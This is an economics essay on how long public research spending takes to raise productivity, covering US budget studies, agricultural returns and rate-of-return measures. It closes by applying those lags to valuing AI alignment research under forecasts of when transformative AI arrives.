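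Part of the reason is geography. A state experiment station breeds wheat for local soils, so local yields should respond to local spending, whereas a published theorem or chemical reaction is available everywhere. Adams dealt with this by counting the world's papers, but the cross-country models depend on a guess about how knowledge travels. Van Elk and colleagues mainly used migration between countries as a proxy. When they used distance instead, one elasticity rose from a statistically insignificant 0.006 to a significant 0.091.

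Results also spread between fields, but less easily than within them. Adams reports that a scientific paper is 10 to 100 times more likely to cite a given paper in its own field than one in another field. University research also has more localised effects on companies than other companies' research does, even though anyone can read a journal, which Adams attributes to cooperation between companies and nearby universities. An average lag for "science" therefore combines discoveries that a nearby company uses within a year with discoveries that must first spread across fields and countries.

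Much public research also aims at health, defence or knowledge itself, and its benefits are largely absent from productivity statistics. A study that includes all public research in its R&D stock will therefore tend to find a low return, whatever the lag.

### Where five to twenty years comes from

The common range of 5 to 20 years for basic research seems to combine separate findings, and none of these studies estimated it as a range. The lower end matches the lag of 5 to 10 years for academic computer science and engineering in Adams and Sveikauskas, and the 5 to 8 years before CERN's suppliers filed more patents. The upper end is Adams's estimate for academic science that an industry absorbs directly. The agricultural peaks of roughly 12 to 25 years overlap the upper half of the range.

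The two ends of the range measure different delays, one from a first order to a patent application and the other from publication to productivity. Both are delays before a substantial effect. With a geometric decline after year 20, most of the benefit comes even later.

Ordinary product development has effects after one or two years, which is below the range. Science that reaches an industry through other industries takes about 30 years, longer than the range, and some drug research may also exceed it. For basic physics and chemistry, the later study found lags of 20 to 30 years, which suggests that 20 years is closer to a low estimate than an upper limit. Computer science is the main exception among academic fields, with a shorter lag, but the papers behind that estimate were all published before 1984.

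## What changes in government research budgets show

The cross-country studies lacked budget changes unrelated to expected growth, but the United States has had some. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Congress paid for a new space agency and much more science, mainly to compete with the Soviets. If productivity was unusually high ten years after such a decision, it is unlikely that the government had increased spending because it expected that growth.

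Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, collected changes of this kind made since the Second World War and traced what followed. They have revised the study several times, most recently in December 2025.

### How Fieldhouse and Mertens classified the changes

Fieldhouse and Mertens's data cover five agencies that together account for about 90 percent of federal R&D spending: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They used appropriations, the sums that Congress authorises, instead of actual spending. Companies and universities often know that money is coming years before it arrives and may act on the news, so spending data would date the change too late.

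They looked for budget changes large enough that politicians would have explained them, which they defined as increases of at least 5 percent after inflation or cuts of at least 2.5 percent. They found 257 in the fiscal years 1947 to 2019, and read budget documents, presidential speeches, committee reports and newspaper coverage to find out why each one happened.

They set aside 46 changes that responded to short-run economic conditions. These include the extra money NIH received in the 2009 stimulus package and the cuts to NASA, NIH and NSF early in the Reagan administration. The other 211 were made for other reasons, such as building missile submarines, fighting cancer or reducing the long-term deficit.

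This sorting deals only with short-run motives. Congress might also fund a field because a promising technology has appeared that would have raised productivity anyway. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore controlled for variables that should help predict such gains, including past productivity and share prices in technology, manufacturing and health companies. Using all the budget changes, without sorting them, gave nearly the same results. This suggests that responses to recessions and stimulus packages don't bias the estimates much, but slower influences that the controls miss still could.

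### Local projections

To trace the effects, Fieldhouse and Mertens used local projections, a method that runs a separate regression for each length of time after an event. In simplified form, the regression for h quarters after a budget change is

ln Aₜ₊ₕ = cₕ + γₕzₜ + controls + vₜ₊ₕ

Here zₜ is the change in appropriations in quarter t, divided by the stock of government R&D a year earlier, and v is the error term. The coefficient γₕ measures how much higher productivity is h quarters later. Running the regression for every h from 0 to 59 and plotting the coefficients gives a response curve that covers 15 years.

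A local projection lets the estimated lag curve take any shape, so it can fall, have several peaks or even turn negative. A free-form distributed lag is equally flexible, but it has to separate the effects of dozens of nearly identical past budgets in one regression. A local projection estimates the effect of one budget change at a time. Once the regression controls for earlier appropriations, the remaining variation in that change is mostly unexpected and much less correlated with earlier budgets.

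The method makes the estimates less precise. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that national data provide only about 70 years of one country's history. The 74 years in this study contain fewer than five non-overlapping 15-year periods.

The curve also starts from the appropriation, while lag weights start from the spending. If rₖ is the percentage change in research spending k years after the appropriation, and spending was steady beforehand, then the response after h years is approximately

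β(w₀rₕ + w₁rₕ₋₁ + … + wₕr₀)

The response therefore combines the delay between appropriation and spending with the delay between spending and its effects. If an agency spends half of an appropriation in year 1 and half in year 2, the weights from the first worked example (0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 at lags of two, three and four years) imply that the effects arrive in years 3 to 6, in shares of 10, 35, 40 and 15 percent. They peak in year 5, although the effects of each year's spending peak after only three years.

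### When spending, patents and productivity respond

The table shows what follows an unexpected increase in nondefence appropriations. Fieldhouse and Mertens scaled the increase so that the total stock of government R&D is 1 percent larger at its peak.

| Outcome | Timing, in years after the appropriation | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nondefence R&D spending | starts to rise after about 1.5, peaks at about 6, falls below its old path after 10 to 12 | – |
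| Number of researchers | higher in years 3 to 8 | 0.5 percent |
| New books on technology | higher in years 3 to 8 | – |
| Stock of government R&D | peaks in years 8 to 10 | 1 percent (by construction) |
| New doctorates in science and engineering | higher from year 7 or 8, peak at about 10 | over 1 percent |
| Patents, weighted by economic value | higher in years 7 to 13 | 2 percent |
| Total factor productivity | clearly higher in years 8 to 15 | about 0.2 percent |

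The effects appear in a plausible order. Agencies first spend more, then the number of researchers grows, valuable patents follow, and productivity rises last. Output per hour worked, a separate measure, begins to rise after three years and is about 0.25 percent higher after 15 years.

The size and timing of the productivity effect are less certain than the sequence. The next table gives the estimated percentage increase in TFP in the main version and in three of the alternatives, with 95 percent error bands in brackets.

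| Version | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.25) | 0.19 (0.12 to 0.26) |
| Also controlling for public infrastructure | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.20) | 0.13 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.18) |
| Also controlling for the relative price of R&D | 0.02 (−0.14 to 0.19) | 0.25 (0.09 to 0.40) | 0.41 (0.18 to 0.64) |
| Controls from the past six quarters instead of four | 0.23 (−0.02 to 0.48) | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.55) | 0.11 (−0.07 to 0.29) |

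In the main version, the band is narrower at 15 years than at 5, although one would expect the more distant effect to be less certain. Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that bands at long horizons may be too narrow with any of the standard methods. The differences between versions are probably a better guide to the uncertainty. Across all 17 versions they tabulate, the effect after 15 years ranges from 0.11 to 0.41 percent.

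The results also depend on a few unusual years. NASA received the largest part of the extra money, much of it during the space race. Leaving out NASA's appropriations gives a productivity gain of similar size but with wider error bands. Leaving out five-year periods around 1960 makes the related estimate of the research elasticity only marginally significant, or in a few cases insignificant.

### From spending to productivity

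Much of the delay comes before researchers spend the money. Nondefence R&D spending barely changes for six quarters after an appropriation and takes about six years to peak. Slow payment can explain only part of that lag. One budget increase tends to be followed by others, so the peak probably also reflects spending from later appropriations.

The remaining delay, from spending to productivity, is harder to estimate. Of the three dates tabulated, the productivity effect is largest at year 15 in 12 versions and at year 10 in the other five. Those dates are roughly four to nine years after the peak in spending. The lag could be longer, because productivity may still have been rising when the curve ended.

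Even this rough figure is hard to reconcile with the slowest agricultural curve, a gamma curve that peaks in year 24. Ten years after an appropriation, money spent in year 2 has had eight years to take effect, and money spent in year 6 has had four. On that curve, research has about 3 percent of its peak effect after eight years and under 0.1 percent after four, so a clear gain by year 10 would imply an implausibly large gain later. The curve that peaks in year 13 fits much better, with 72 percent after eight years and 22 percent after four. The early response is good evidence against using the 24-year curve for government research as a whole, though some of that research may still pay off very slowly.

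### Defence research

Defence appropriations also raise the stock of government R&D, but Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting increase in productivity within 15 years. In the main version, TFP was higher between years 2 and 8 and then fell, but neither the rise nor the fall was robust. Estimates of the research elasticity for defence ranged from −0.13 to 0.20, all with wide error bands, so the effect could be positive, negative or zero.

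Secrecy is one possible reason, since other companies can't build on classified results. The type of work also differs. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, while up to 32 cents of each extra nondefence dollar went to basic research and up to 20 cents to applied research. But defence research may take longer to reach civilian industry, and 15 years of results aren't enough to tell a late effect from no effect.

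### The return, and the depreciation rate behind it

The response curve and the estimated return both depend on an assumed depreciation rate, because both use the stock of government R&D. Fieldhouse and Mertens used the stock to scale the results for the curve and as a control. The return depends on the stock more directly, since it is the yearly gain in output per dollar of stock. Part of the productivity gain may also come from public building. For each extra dollar of nondefence R&D stock, the stock of public structures such as schools, roads and water systems rose by up to $1.46. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted the likely effect of infrastructure, using elasticities from earlier research. They then estimated the research elasticity that best matched the remaining productivity response to the response of the R&D stock, which was about 0.11.

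Fieldhouse and Mertens took the stock from BEA's accounts, which use a geometric model with average depreciation of about 16 percent a year and no gestation lag. Alston and colleagues call this kind of model implausible. Fieldhouse and Mertens defend it by pointing out that the two response curves have similar shapes. The similarity is some evidence for short lags, but they did not test a stock with a gestation lag, which might have fitted as well or better.

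They did vary the depreciation rate:

| Average depreciation rate | Research elasticity | Net return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 123 percent |
| 16 percent | 0.11 | 155 percent |
| 32 percent | 0.09 | 181 percent |

As in studies of company R&D, a higher assumed depreciation rate gives a higher return. The return is high at every rate in the table, but its exact size depends on the true depreciation rate, which can't be determined from these data.

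The main estimates of the return run from 140 to 210 percent a year before subtracting depreciation. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave 150 to 300 percent, and Fieldhouse and Mertens had lowered the range by November 2024. They obtained 85 to 140 percent in a check that held the elasticities constant as the mix of defence and nondefence research changed. Revisions and differences this large are a reason to treat the return as high but imprecisely measured.

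Others have used these findings to forecast the effects of new spending. According to *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, fully funding the research increases in the US CHIPS and Science Act would begin to raise productivity within a few years, and the gain would reach 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more.

### Evidence from companies

Dyèvre's *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (2023) used the same kind of political event but compared companies with each other. When NASA's budget rises, companies that patent in NASA's fields should benefit more than companies that don't. Dyèvre measured this overlap in fields with Jaffe's formula and applied it to 17 federal agencies and 6,499 observations of companies over five-year periods. A 1 percent increase in a company's exposure to publicly funded patents raised its productivity by about 0.025 percent over the next five years,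 and the gain was still there after ten years.

The estimate rose to 0.07 percent when Dyèvre used only the budget changes with the clearest political causes. A different method gave about 0.08 percent. It used differences in leniency among patent examiners, which affect how many patents an agency obtains. The January 2024 version of the paper reported 0.17 percent, apparently because it measured value added per worker instead of TFP.

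These results are less informative about lags than they look, because Dyèvre fixed most of the timing in advance. The model compares an agency's budget in one year with its patents five years later and with companies' productivity growth over the five years after that, so it measures the effect 5 to 10 years after the funding. Dyèvre based this choice on earlier studies of how long inventions take to reach the market, including Mansfield's survey, where the average was 6.4 years with a 15-year cutoff.

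Dyèvre estimated one part of the delay, finding that agencies' patents respond most strongly nine years after a funding increase. The estimate is imprecise because it covers only 17 agencies. The nine-year peak falls within years 7 to 13, when Fieldhouse and Mertens found more valuable patents. But the two studies rely on many of the same political events, so their agreement only partly confirms the timing.

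Both studies conclude that weaker public research contributed to the slowdown in American productivity growth. Dyèvre uses the company estimates in a model of the whole economy and attributes about a third of the decline in TFP growth between 1950 and 2017 to weaker public research. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute a fifth to a quarter of the slowdown after the 1960s to slower growth in government R&D. Dyèvre's estimate depends on more assumptions, including how companies compete and how private research responds to public research.

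### Demand can arrive before knowledge

A government that hires engineers raises their incomes at once, whatever they discover. The engineers spend more, and companies may invest to meet the extra demand. Studies that measure GDP include these effects, so they can show a benefit from research spending long before anyone uses the results.

*Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier* (Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato, 2026) studies this wider effect using quarterly US data from 1947 to 2018. The "supermultiplier" is the combined rise in consumption and investment that follows an increase in government spending. To separate cause from effect, they assume that public R&D does not respond to the economy within the same quarter. They find that public R&D raised GDP, private R&D, investment and consumption, with similar effects for military and civilian research.

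That last result seems to conflict with the difference Fieldhouse and Mertens found between defence and nondefence research. Both findings could be right if military research creates demand but spreads little useful knowledge. Fieldhouse and Mertens adjust their productivity measure for how hard companies work their staff and machines, which should remove much of the demand effect. They also found that nondefence appropriations had no noticeable effect on GDP in the short run.

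Demand is a poor explanation for gains that appear after eight years or more. Dyèvre cites a study of aircraft factories in which the productivity gains from extra government orders began to fade after 15 months. Since a fast rise in GDP could come from demand, it is weak evidence for a short research lag. A delayed rise in productivity is better evidence that knowledge, or new infrastructure, is having an effect.

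Estimates of the demand effect are also unsettled. Boysen-Hogrefe argued that an earlier study by Deleidi and Mazzucato gave strong results mainly for 1966 to 1985, and that military research later displaced private research. Ciaffi and colleagues reply that their new estimates are broadly similar across periods. They also report that another team estimated in an early version of its paper that each dollar of Space Race spending raised local output by 2.4 dollars, but lowered the estimate to about 0.3 dollars in the published version.

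### How much of this is about basic research

The response curve combines the effects of basic research with those of applied research and development. On average, 34 cents of each federal nondefence research dollar goes to basic research, and the rest goes to applied research and development. If basic research had its peak effect after 24 years and the other work after eight, almost all the gains in the first 15 years would come from the other work, and the curve could look much as it does now.

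Comparing agencies could help isolate the effect of basic research, because NSF mainly funds basic research at universities, but Fieldhouse and Mertens leave separate estimates by agency and by type of research to future work. They do find that the productivity gain comes somewhat sooner when NASA's appropriations are excluded, whereas it should come later if the remaining agencies did slower work. However, the remaining appropriations also fund NIH's applied medical research and civilian energy projects, and the error bands are wide enough to make any difference in timing doubtful.

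Basic research may also help the economy before anyone applies its findings. Grants pay for doctoral students, and the number of new doctorates rises seven or eight years after the appropriation. If those graduates take jobs in industry, companies could benefit from their skills well before the discoveries in their theses become useful. The early gain from funding basic research would then be real, but the delay before it would reflect how long it takes to train people rather than to apply findings.

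In Dyèvre's patent data, scientific papers make up 22 percent of the citations in publicly funded patents and 6 percent in privately funded ones. Dyèvre also cites a study that found that the papers cited in patents were 17 years old on average. An agency's patent nine years after a budget increase may therefore draw more on science from before the increase than on the basic research the increase paid for.

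Some of the benefit goes to other countries, so a study of US productivity doesn't measure it. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to 69 other economies from 1980 to 2019. An increase in US appropriations equal to 1 percent of the federal R&D stock raised foreign productivity by about 1 percent after 12 years. Nondefence research accounted for most of the effect, which was concentrated outside the OECD's mostly rich member countries. De Souza and colleagues think the likely channels include openly published science and trade in equipment. They estimate that the United States captures only about half of the total benefit.

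The 12-year figure is again measured from the appropriation and covers all types of research together. If basic research has its largest effect 24 years after the money is spent, money spent in year 6 would have its largest effect 30 years after the appropriation, which is twice as far ahead as the response curve extends.

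## From lag weights to rates of return

To judge whether research was worth its cost, economists need the lag weights, the research elasticity and an inflation-adjusted discount rate, r. They divide a benefit that arrives in s years by (1 + r)ˢ to get its present value. A dollar that arrives in 24 years is worth 49 cents today at a discount rate of 3 percent, and 10 cents at 10 percent.

### Putting a value on a lag

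Suppose an industry's output is worth V a year, and it has spent R a year on research for a long time. If the lag weights sum to one, its knowledge stock equals R. After s years, an extra dollar of research has raised the stock by a proportion wₛ/R. With an elasticity of β, the benefit in dollars is:

benefit in year s = β × (V/R) × wₛ

The benefit-cost ratio of the extra dollar is the sum of the present values:

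benefit-cost ratio = β × (V/R) × Σ wₛ/(1 + r)ˢ

The internal rate of return is the value of r that makes this ratio equal to 1.

With an elasticity of 0.3 and research spending at 4 percent of output, V/R is 25, and the extra dollar brings $7.50 of benefits before discounting. The table applies three lags to that $7.50: a geometric model that starts a year after the spending and has 15 percent depreciation, and the two gamma curves estimated for US farming.

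| Lag | Benefit-cost ratio at 3 percent | Benefit-cost ratio at 10 percent | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, peak in year 1 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 98 percent |
| Gamma, peak in year 13 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 17 percent |
| Gamma, peak in year 24 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 9 percent |

Raising the discount rate from 3 to 10 percent lowers the ratio by 28 percent for the geometric lag and by 78 percent for the slowest curve, enough to turn a good investment into a losing one. This result isn't general, because every ratio would double if research cost 2 percent of output instead of 4. The example also holds output constant, and the late benefits would be larger in a growing industry.

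The internal rates of return differ far more than the ratios at a 3 percent discount rate. Calculating a high internal rate of return means discounting the project's benefits at that high rate, so late benefits count for almost nothing.

Alston and colleagues simulated this kind of calculation for the 48 states. They added $1,000 to a state's research budget in 1950, used the curve that peaks in year 24 to trace the extra productivity in every state until 2002, and discounted at 3 percent. On average, each dollar returned $21 to the state that spent it and $32 to the whole country. The states' own ratios ranged from 2.4 in Rhode Island to 57.8 in Iowa. Both averages are far above the 3.5 in the example, partly because research budgets in 1950 were much smaller relative to farm output.

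Ratios this high are easy to doubt, so Alston and colleagues checked them without a lag model. They added up the value of all the growth in farm productivity from 1949 to 2002 and divided the total by public spending on research and farm advice from 1929 to 1982, with both sums carried forward to 2002 at 3 percent interest. The result was 25.6 to 1 if public research is credited with all the growth, and 12.8 to 1 if it is credited with half.

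### What happens when a study cuts the lag short

Alston and Pardey explain that leaving out late effects can bias the estimated return in either direction, depending on the kind of study. Suppose a dollar of research yields one dollar after 10 years and another after 30. Its true internal rate of return is 3.9 percent. Someone who counts only the first 20 years of benefits misses the second dollar and calculates a return of zero.

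A regression that includes only the last 20 years of spending instead attributes most of the effect of earlier budgets to recent ones, because the two rose together. In the extreme case, the estimated benefit is two dollars after 10 years, a return of 7.2 percent. The regression omits some late benefits and overstates early ones, and the overstatement usually matters more because early benefits are discounted less.

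The broadest evidence on this comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier work, that Alston and four co-authors published in 2000. It covers 292 studies of agricultural research. Alston (2010), in *The Benefits from Agricultural Research and Development, Innovation, and Productivity Growth*, sorts the estimates by the length of lag they assumed:

| Length of lag | Number of estimates | Median internal rate of return |
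|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 years | 370 | 56 percent |
| 11 to 20 years | 490 | 44 percent |
| 21 to 30 years | 358 | 54 percent |
| 31 to 40 years | 152 | 41 percent |
| Over 40 years, but finite | 113 | 19 percent |
| Infinite | 57 | 35 percent |

Longer lags tend to go with lower returns, but the decline is uneven. Estimates that leave out the gestation lag have a median return of 59 percent, compared with 47 percent for those that include one. Comparing medians can't isolate the effect of truncation, however, because the studies also differ in country, crop and method, and individual estimates range from −100 to 5,645 percent even without two extreme outliers. Nor can it settle whether basic research has higher returns than applied research. The median was 61 percent for basic research and 46 percent for applied research, but only 30 estimates covered basic research.

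In 1998, Alston and colleagues ran a cleaner test by varying the lag on the same data, which covered US farm productivity from 1949 to 1991 and public research spending since 1890. With a quadratic lag, the estimated return was 22.5 percent when the lag ended after 20 years, 8.1 percent after 30 and 6.5 percent after 35. The weights added up to nearly the same total each time, so the return fell because the benefits came later. Their preferred lag ran from year 4 to year 50 and gave a return of 6.8 percent, close to what an ordinary investment earns.

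The same paper reports a return of 47.8 percent from Huffman and Evenson's trapezoid, but truncation probably explains only part of that gap. The trapezoid's weights add up to about 120 and those of the preferred lag to about 9, which surprised Alston and colleagues. Free-form weights for years 0 to 30 add up to 115, while a quadratic over the same years adds up to 8. Since regressions estimate the total effect much better than its timing, something besides the shape of the lag seems to have changed between these models.

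The 6.8 percent return is also for research at the average budget of the period. For money spent in 1948, when budgets were small relative to farm output, the preferred lags imply a return of about 30 percent. The 1998 results are good evidence that a longer lag lowers the measured return, but weaker evidence that farm research earned only a normal return.

Truncation can also lower the estimate, as the later data on 48 states show. Cutting the maximum lag from 50 years to 20 raised the benefit-cost ratio for the US Department of Agriculture's own research from 17.5 to 33.7. For state research, it raised the national ratio from 32.1 to 36.3 but lowered the ratio based only on benefits within the state from 21.0 to 14.8.

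### How 19 percent became 9 percent

In 2010, Alston reported that the ratios of 21 and 32 to 1 for US states corresponded to internal rates of return of 18.9 and 22.7 percent a year. A 2011 journal article by Alston and colleagues gives the same ratios, but lists the returns as 9 and 10 percent. The costs and benefits are the same in both, but the lower figures are *modified* internal rates of return, which make a different assumption about the rate at which benefits are reinvested.

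Let I be the sum invested, Bₙ the benefit after n years and N the number of years until the evaluation ends. The conventional rate i solves

Σ Bₙ(1 + i)^(N−n) = I(1 + i)^N

Written this way, every benefit appears to earn interest at rate i from the year it arrives until year N. The modified rate m lets the benefits earn an outside rate r instead:

Σ Bₙ(1 + r)^(N−n) = I(1 + m)^N

Alston and colleagues set r at 3 percent, the rate they had used for the benefit-cost ratios. The left-hand side is then the benefit-cost ratio multiplied by I(1 + r)^N, so

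1 + m = (1 + r) × (benefit-cost ratio)^(1/N)

A ratio of 21 over the 52 years from 1950 to 2002 gives 1.03 × 21^(1/52) = 1.092, or a return of 9.2 percent a year. A ratio of 32 gives 10.1 percent. The published figures are slightly lower, at 8.8 and 9.9 percent, because they are averages of the 48 states' separate rates.

Alston and colleagues changed the measure because the government pays for farm research but the benefits go to farmers and consumers, who can't reinvest them at 20 percent a year, let alone the 50 percent some studies report. They noted that the roughly $4 billion the United States spent on public farm research in 2005 would grow to more than ten times projected world output by 2040 if it earned 50 percent a year.

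### The dispute over the internal rate of return

Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2014), in *Re-examining the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural Research*, extended the criticism to 2,242 evaluations from 372 studies. They argued that the conventional rate assumes people can reinvest the benefits at the project's own rate of return, which is usually unrealistic. They suggested that policymakers may have found the reported returns implausible, which would help explain why research budgets grew slowly.

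Oehmke (2017) defended the conventional rate in a comment on the article, arguing that decisions about reinvestment belong in the description of the project. Hurley and colleagues replied that conventional rates are 2.5 to 5 times modified rates under a wide range of assumptions.

Oehmke seems right about the arithmetic. A project that costs $1 and pays 50 cents a year forever has an internal rate of return of 50 percent, even if the owner spends every payment. The comparison with world output is valid only if people reinvest the benefits and keep earning 50 percent on them. But a high rate is implausible for research that pays off late. If the whole benefit came in year 24, a return of 50 percent would require nearly $17,000 of benefits for each dollar spent. Returns that high are believable only if the lag is short, and that assumption is in doubt.

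The modified rate is hard to interpret too, because it depends on the reinvestment rate and on when the evaluation ends. A benefit-cost ratio of 21 gives a modified rate of 9.2 percent over 52 years but 14 percent over 30. Rao, Hurley and Pardey, in *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D*, converted 2,126 published estimates using a 10 percent discount rate and a 30-year period. The median benefit-cost ratio was 5.4 and the median modified rate was 16.4 percent, compared with a median of 37.5 percent for the conventional rates in the literature. Their median modified rate is well above the 9.9 percent for US states, even though the states had a much higher benefit-cost ratio, because they used a higher reinvestment rate and a shorter period.

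Rao and colleagues also found that benefit-cost ratios and internal rates of return rank projects differently. The difference is especially large between fast and slow research. In the worked example, the internal rate of return is 11 times as high for the geometric lag as for the slowest curve, while the benefit-cost ratio at a 3 percent discount rate is less than twice as high. A benefit-cost ratio at a stated discount rate is therefore the better guide for choosing between fast and slow research. Rao and colleagues point out that Griliches was already sceptical of the internal rate of return. Some later reviews have moved away from it. *Agri-food R&D* (Pardey 2022) describes converting the results of hundreds of studies into comparable benefit-cost ratios.

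### What a longer delay costs

The effect of delay is easiest to see in a model where all the benefits move back together. Alston supposes that a country spends R on farm research every year, and that after L years this raises productivity by a proportion g each year from then on. If output would otherwise stay constant and r is greater than g,

benefit-cost ratio = (V/R) × g/(r − g) × 1/(1 + r)^L

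With research at 4 percent of output and productivity growth of 2 percent, the ratio at a 3 percent discount rate is 37.2 for a 10-year delay and 27.7 for a 20-year delay. At a 5 percent rate, the ratios are 10.2 and 6.3. Doubling the delay lowers the ratio by between a quarter and two-fifths, while raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 percent lowers it by more than 70 percent.

Jones and Summers applied similar reasoning to the whole US economy. In their basic calculation, one year of R&D produces one year of normal growth in output per person, and the gain is permanent. The benefit per dollar is g/(r × x), where g is the growth rate, r is the discount rate and x is R&D as a share of output. With g at 1.8 percent, r at 5 percent and x at 2.7 percent, each dollar returns $13.30.

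They treat the time between research and its benefit as a delay. If output is otherwise constant, a delay of D years divides the benefit-cost ratio by 1.05^D at a 5 percent discount rate. The ratio falls from 13.3 to about 9.7 with their middle estimate of 6.5 years, to 5.0 with a 20-year delay and to 3.1 with a 30-year delay. At a 10 percent discount rate, research with a 20-year delay would only break even. The basic calculation assumes that R&D produces all growth in output per person, so the proportional reduction from delay is more reliable than the level of the return.

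Slow research can be a good investment at ordinary discount rates, provided its benefits last. At 3 percent, a product improvement that saves $1 a year for ten years, starting next year, is worth $8.50 today, while a discovery that saves $1 a year forever, starting in year 21, is worth $18.50. At 10 percent, the improvement is worth $6.10 and the discovery $1.50. If the discovery saved money for only ten years, it would be worth $4.70 at 3 percent.

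## What the lags imply when transformative AI may arrive soon

If transformative AI arrives in year 10, alignment research that matures in year 24 does nothing to make that system safe, and lowering the interest rate doesn't change that. Discounting alone would shrink the late benefit but never reduce it to zero.

A benefit-cost ratio adds up every year's benefits, but the value of alignment research depends mostly on how much people know when they build transformative AI. A result that was useful in year 4 but obsolete by year 10 doesn't help someone building it in year 10. The benefit should therefore be measured by the lag weight at the arrival date rather than the sum of the weights up to then. This measure leaves out any benefits for weaker AI systems in the meantime.

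### The arrival-date formula

Nobody knows the arrival date, so the weight has to be averaged over the possible dates. If p(T) is the probability that transformative AI arrives T years from now, then

value of a unit of research done now = Σ p(T) × w_T

where w_T is the lag weight after T years. The formula and the numbers worked from it are an illustration made here, not a published estimate.

In one special case, the arrival date does act like an interest rate. Suppose the chance of arrival is the same every year, at h, for as long as AI has not yet arrived. Then p(T) = h(1 − h)^(T−1), and the formula becomes

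value = r × Σ w_T/(1 + r)^T, with r = h/(1 − h)

A steady 20 percent chance each year therefore reduces the value of slow research as much as a 25 percent interest rate would. But forecasters rarely expect the chance to stay constant. Many put a high probability on the next few years and spread the rest over decades, and no single interest rate can reproduce that pattern.

The philosopher Ord makes the closest published calculation in the March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, which discusses writing a book that needs about five years to have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. This is the formula with a lag weight of zero before year 5 and a constant weight afterwards. Real lag weights rise gradually, so the answer depends on their shape.

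The next table shows the weight each curve gives to six possible arrival dates, as a percentage of that curve's largest weight. The curves are the geometric model with 15 percent depreciation and the two gamma curves that Alston and colleagues estimated for US farm research.

| Years until arrival | Geometric, peak in year 0 | Gamma, peak in year 13 | Gamma, peak in year 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61 | 12 | 0.01 |
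| 5 | 44 | 34 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 27 | 72 | 3 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 | 9 |
| 15 | 9 | 96 | 45 |
| 20 | 4 | 68 | 87 |

If transformative AI arrives in five years, the assumed lag shape changes the estimate by a factor of about 190. The geometric model is above the year-13 curve through year 5, then falls below it. It stays above the year-24 curve until year 11.

The year-24 curve is probably too slow for most alignment research. Part of the lag in farm research is biological, and Alston and colleagues allowed lags of up to 50 years partly because they say they were predisposed to "generously" long ones. The geometric model is too fast, so the two are best treated as extremes.

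### A mixed forecast

Suppose a funder gives a 50 percent chance to arrival in 3 years, 30 percent to 8 years and 20 percent to 20 years. For the year-24 curve, the formula gives

(0.5 × 0.0001) + (0.3 × 0.031) + (0.2 × 0.867) = 0.18

and for the geometric model it gives

(0.5 × 0.614) + (0.3 × 0.272) + (0.2 × 0.039) = 0.40

Slow research is worth 18 percent of its peak effect, and quick research is worth 40 percent. A slow project therefore needs a peak effect about 2.2 times as large as a quick project's to be worth the same. Its total effect over all years must be nearly seven times as large, because that effect is spread over decades and only the effect at one moment counts.

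About 95 percent of the slow project's value comes from the 20-year case, which has only a fifth of the probability. Moving 10 percentage points from that case to the 3-year case cuts the value from 18 to 10 percent, and the slow project then needs a peak effect nearly five times as large. For slow research, the important part of a forecast is the probability it gives to late dates, which is hard to infer from the median.

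Using an average date is also a mistake. The average in this forecast is 7.9 years, when the slow curve has reached only 3 percent of its peak. Averaging the weights across the forecast's possible dates gives six times as much.

The year-13 curve does slightly better than the geometric model, at 41 percent, even though half the probability is on a date when the curve has reached only 12 percent of its peak. So a short median doesn't by itself rule out research that takes a decade or so to mature.

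### Forecasts of the arrival date in late 2026

Published forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive range from next year to the second half of the century. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give one of the shortest in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

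Their main evidence is a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their own models had put the chance of that by November at less than 4 percent. Extrapolating recent trends in several ways gave dates for the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028.

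The forecast had changed quickly. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described its timelines as only slightly shorter than before, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A forecast that can change this much in three months is an unreliable basis for a ten-year research plan.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the forecast doesn't follow from METR's report. The report is about AI speeding up AI research. It isn't evidence that an excellent AI researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts in every other field, where data may be harder to collect. Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

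The two sides also disagree about how much AI speeds up research. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would make the company prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models, which seems hard to believe. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of headcount rather than go back from the newest models to an older one, GPT-5.2. This implies a speedup of about 1.3, but it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

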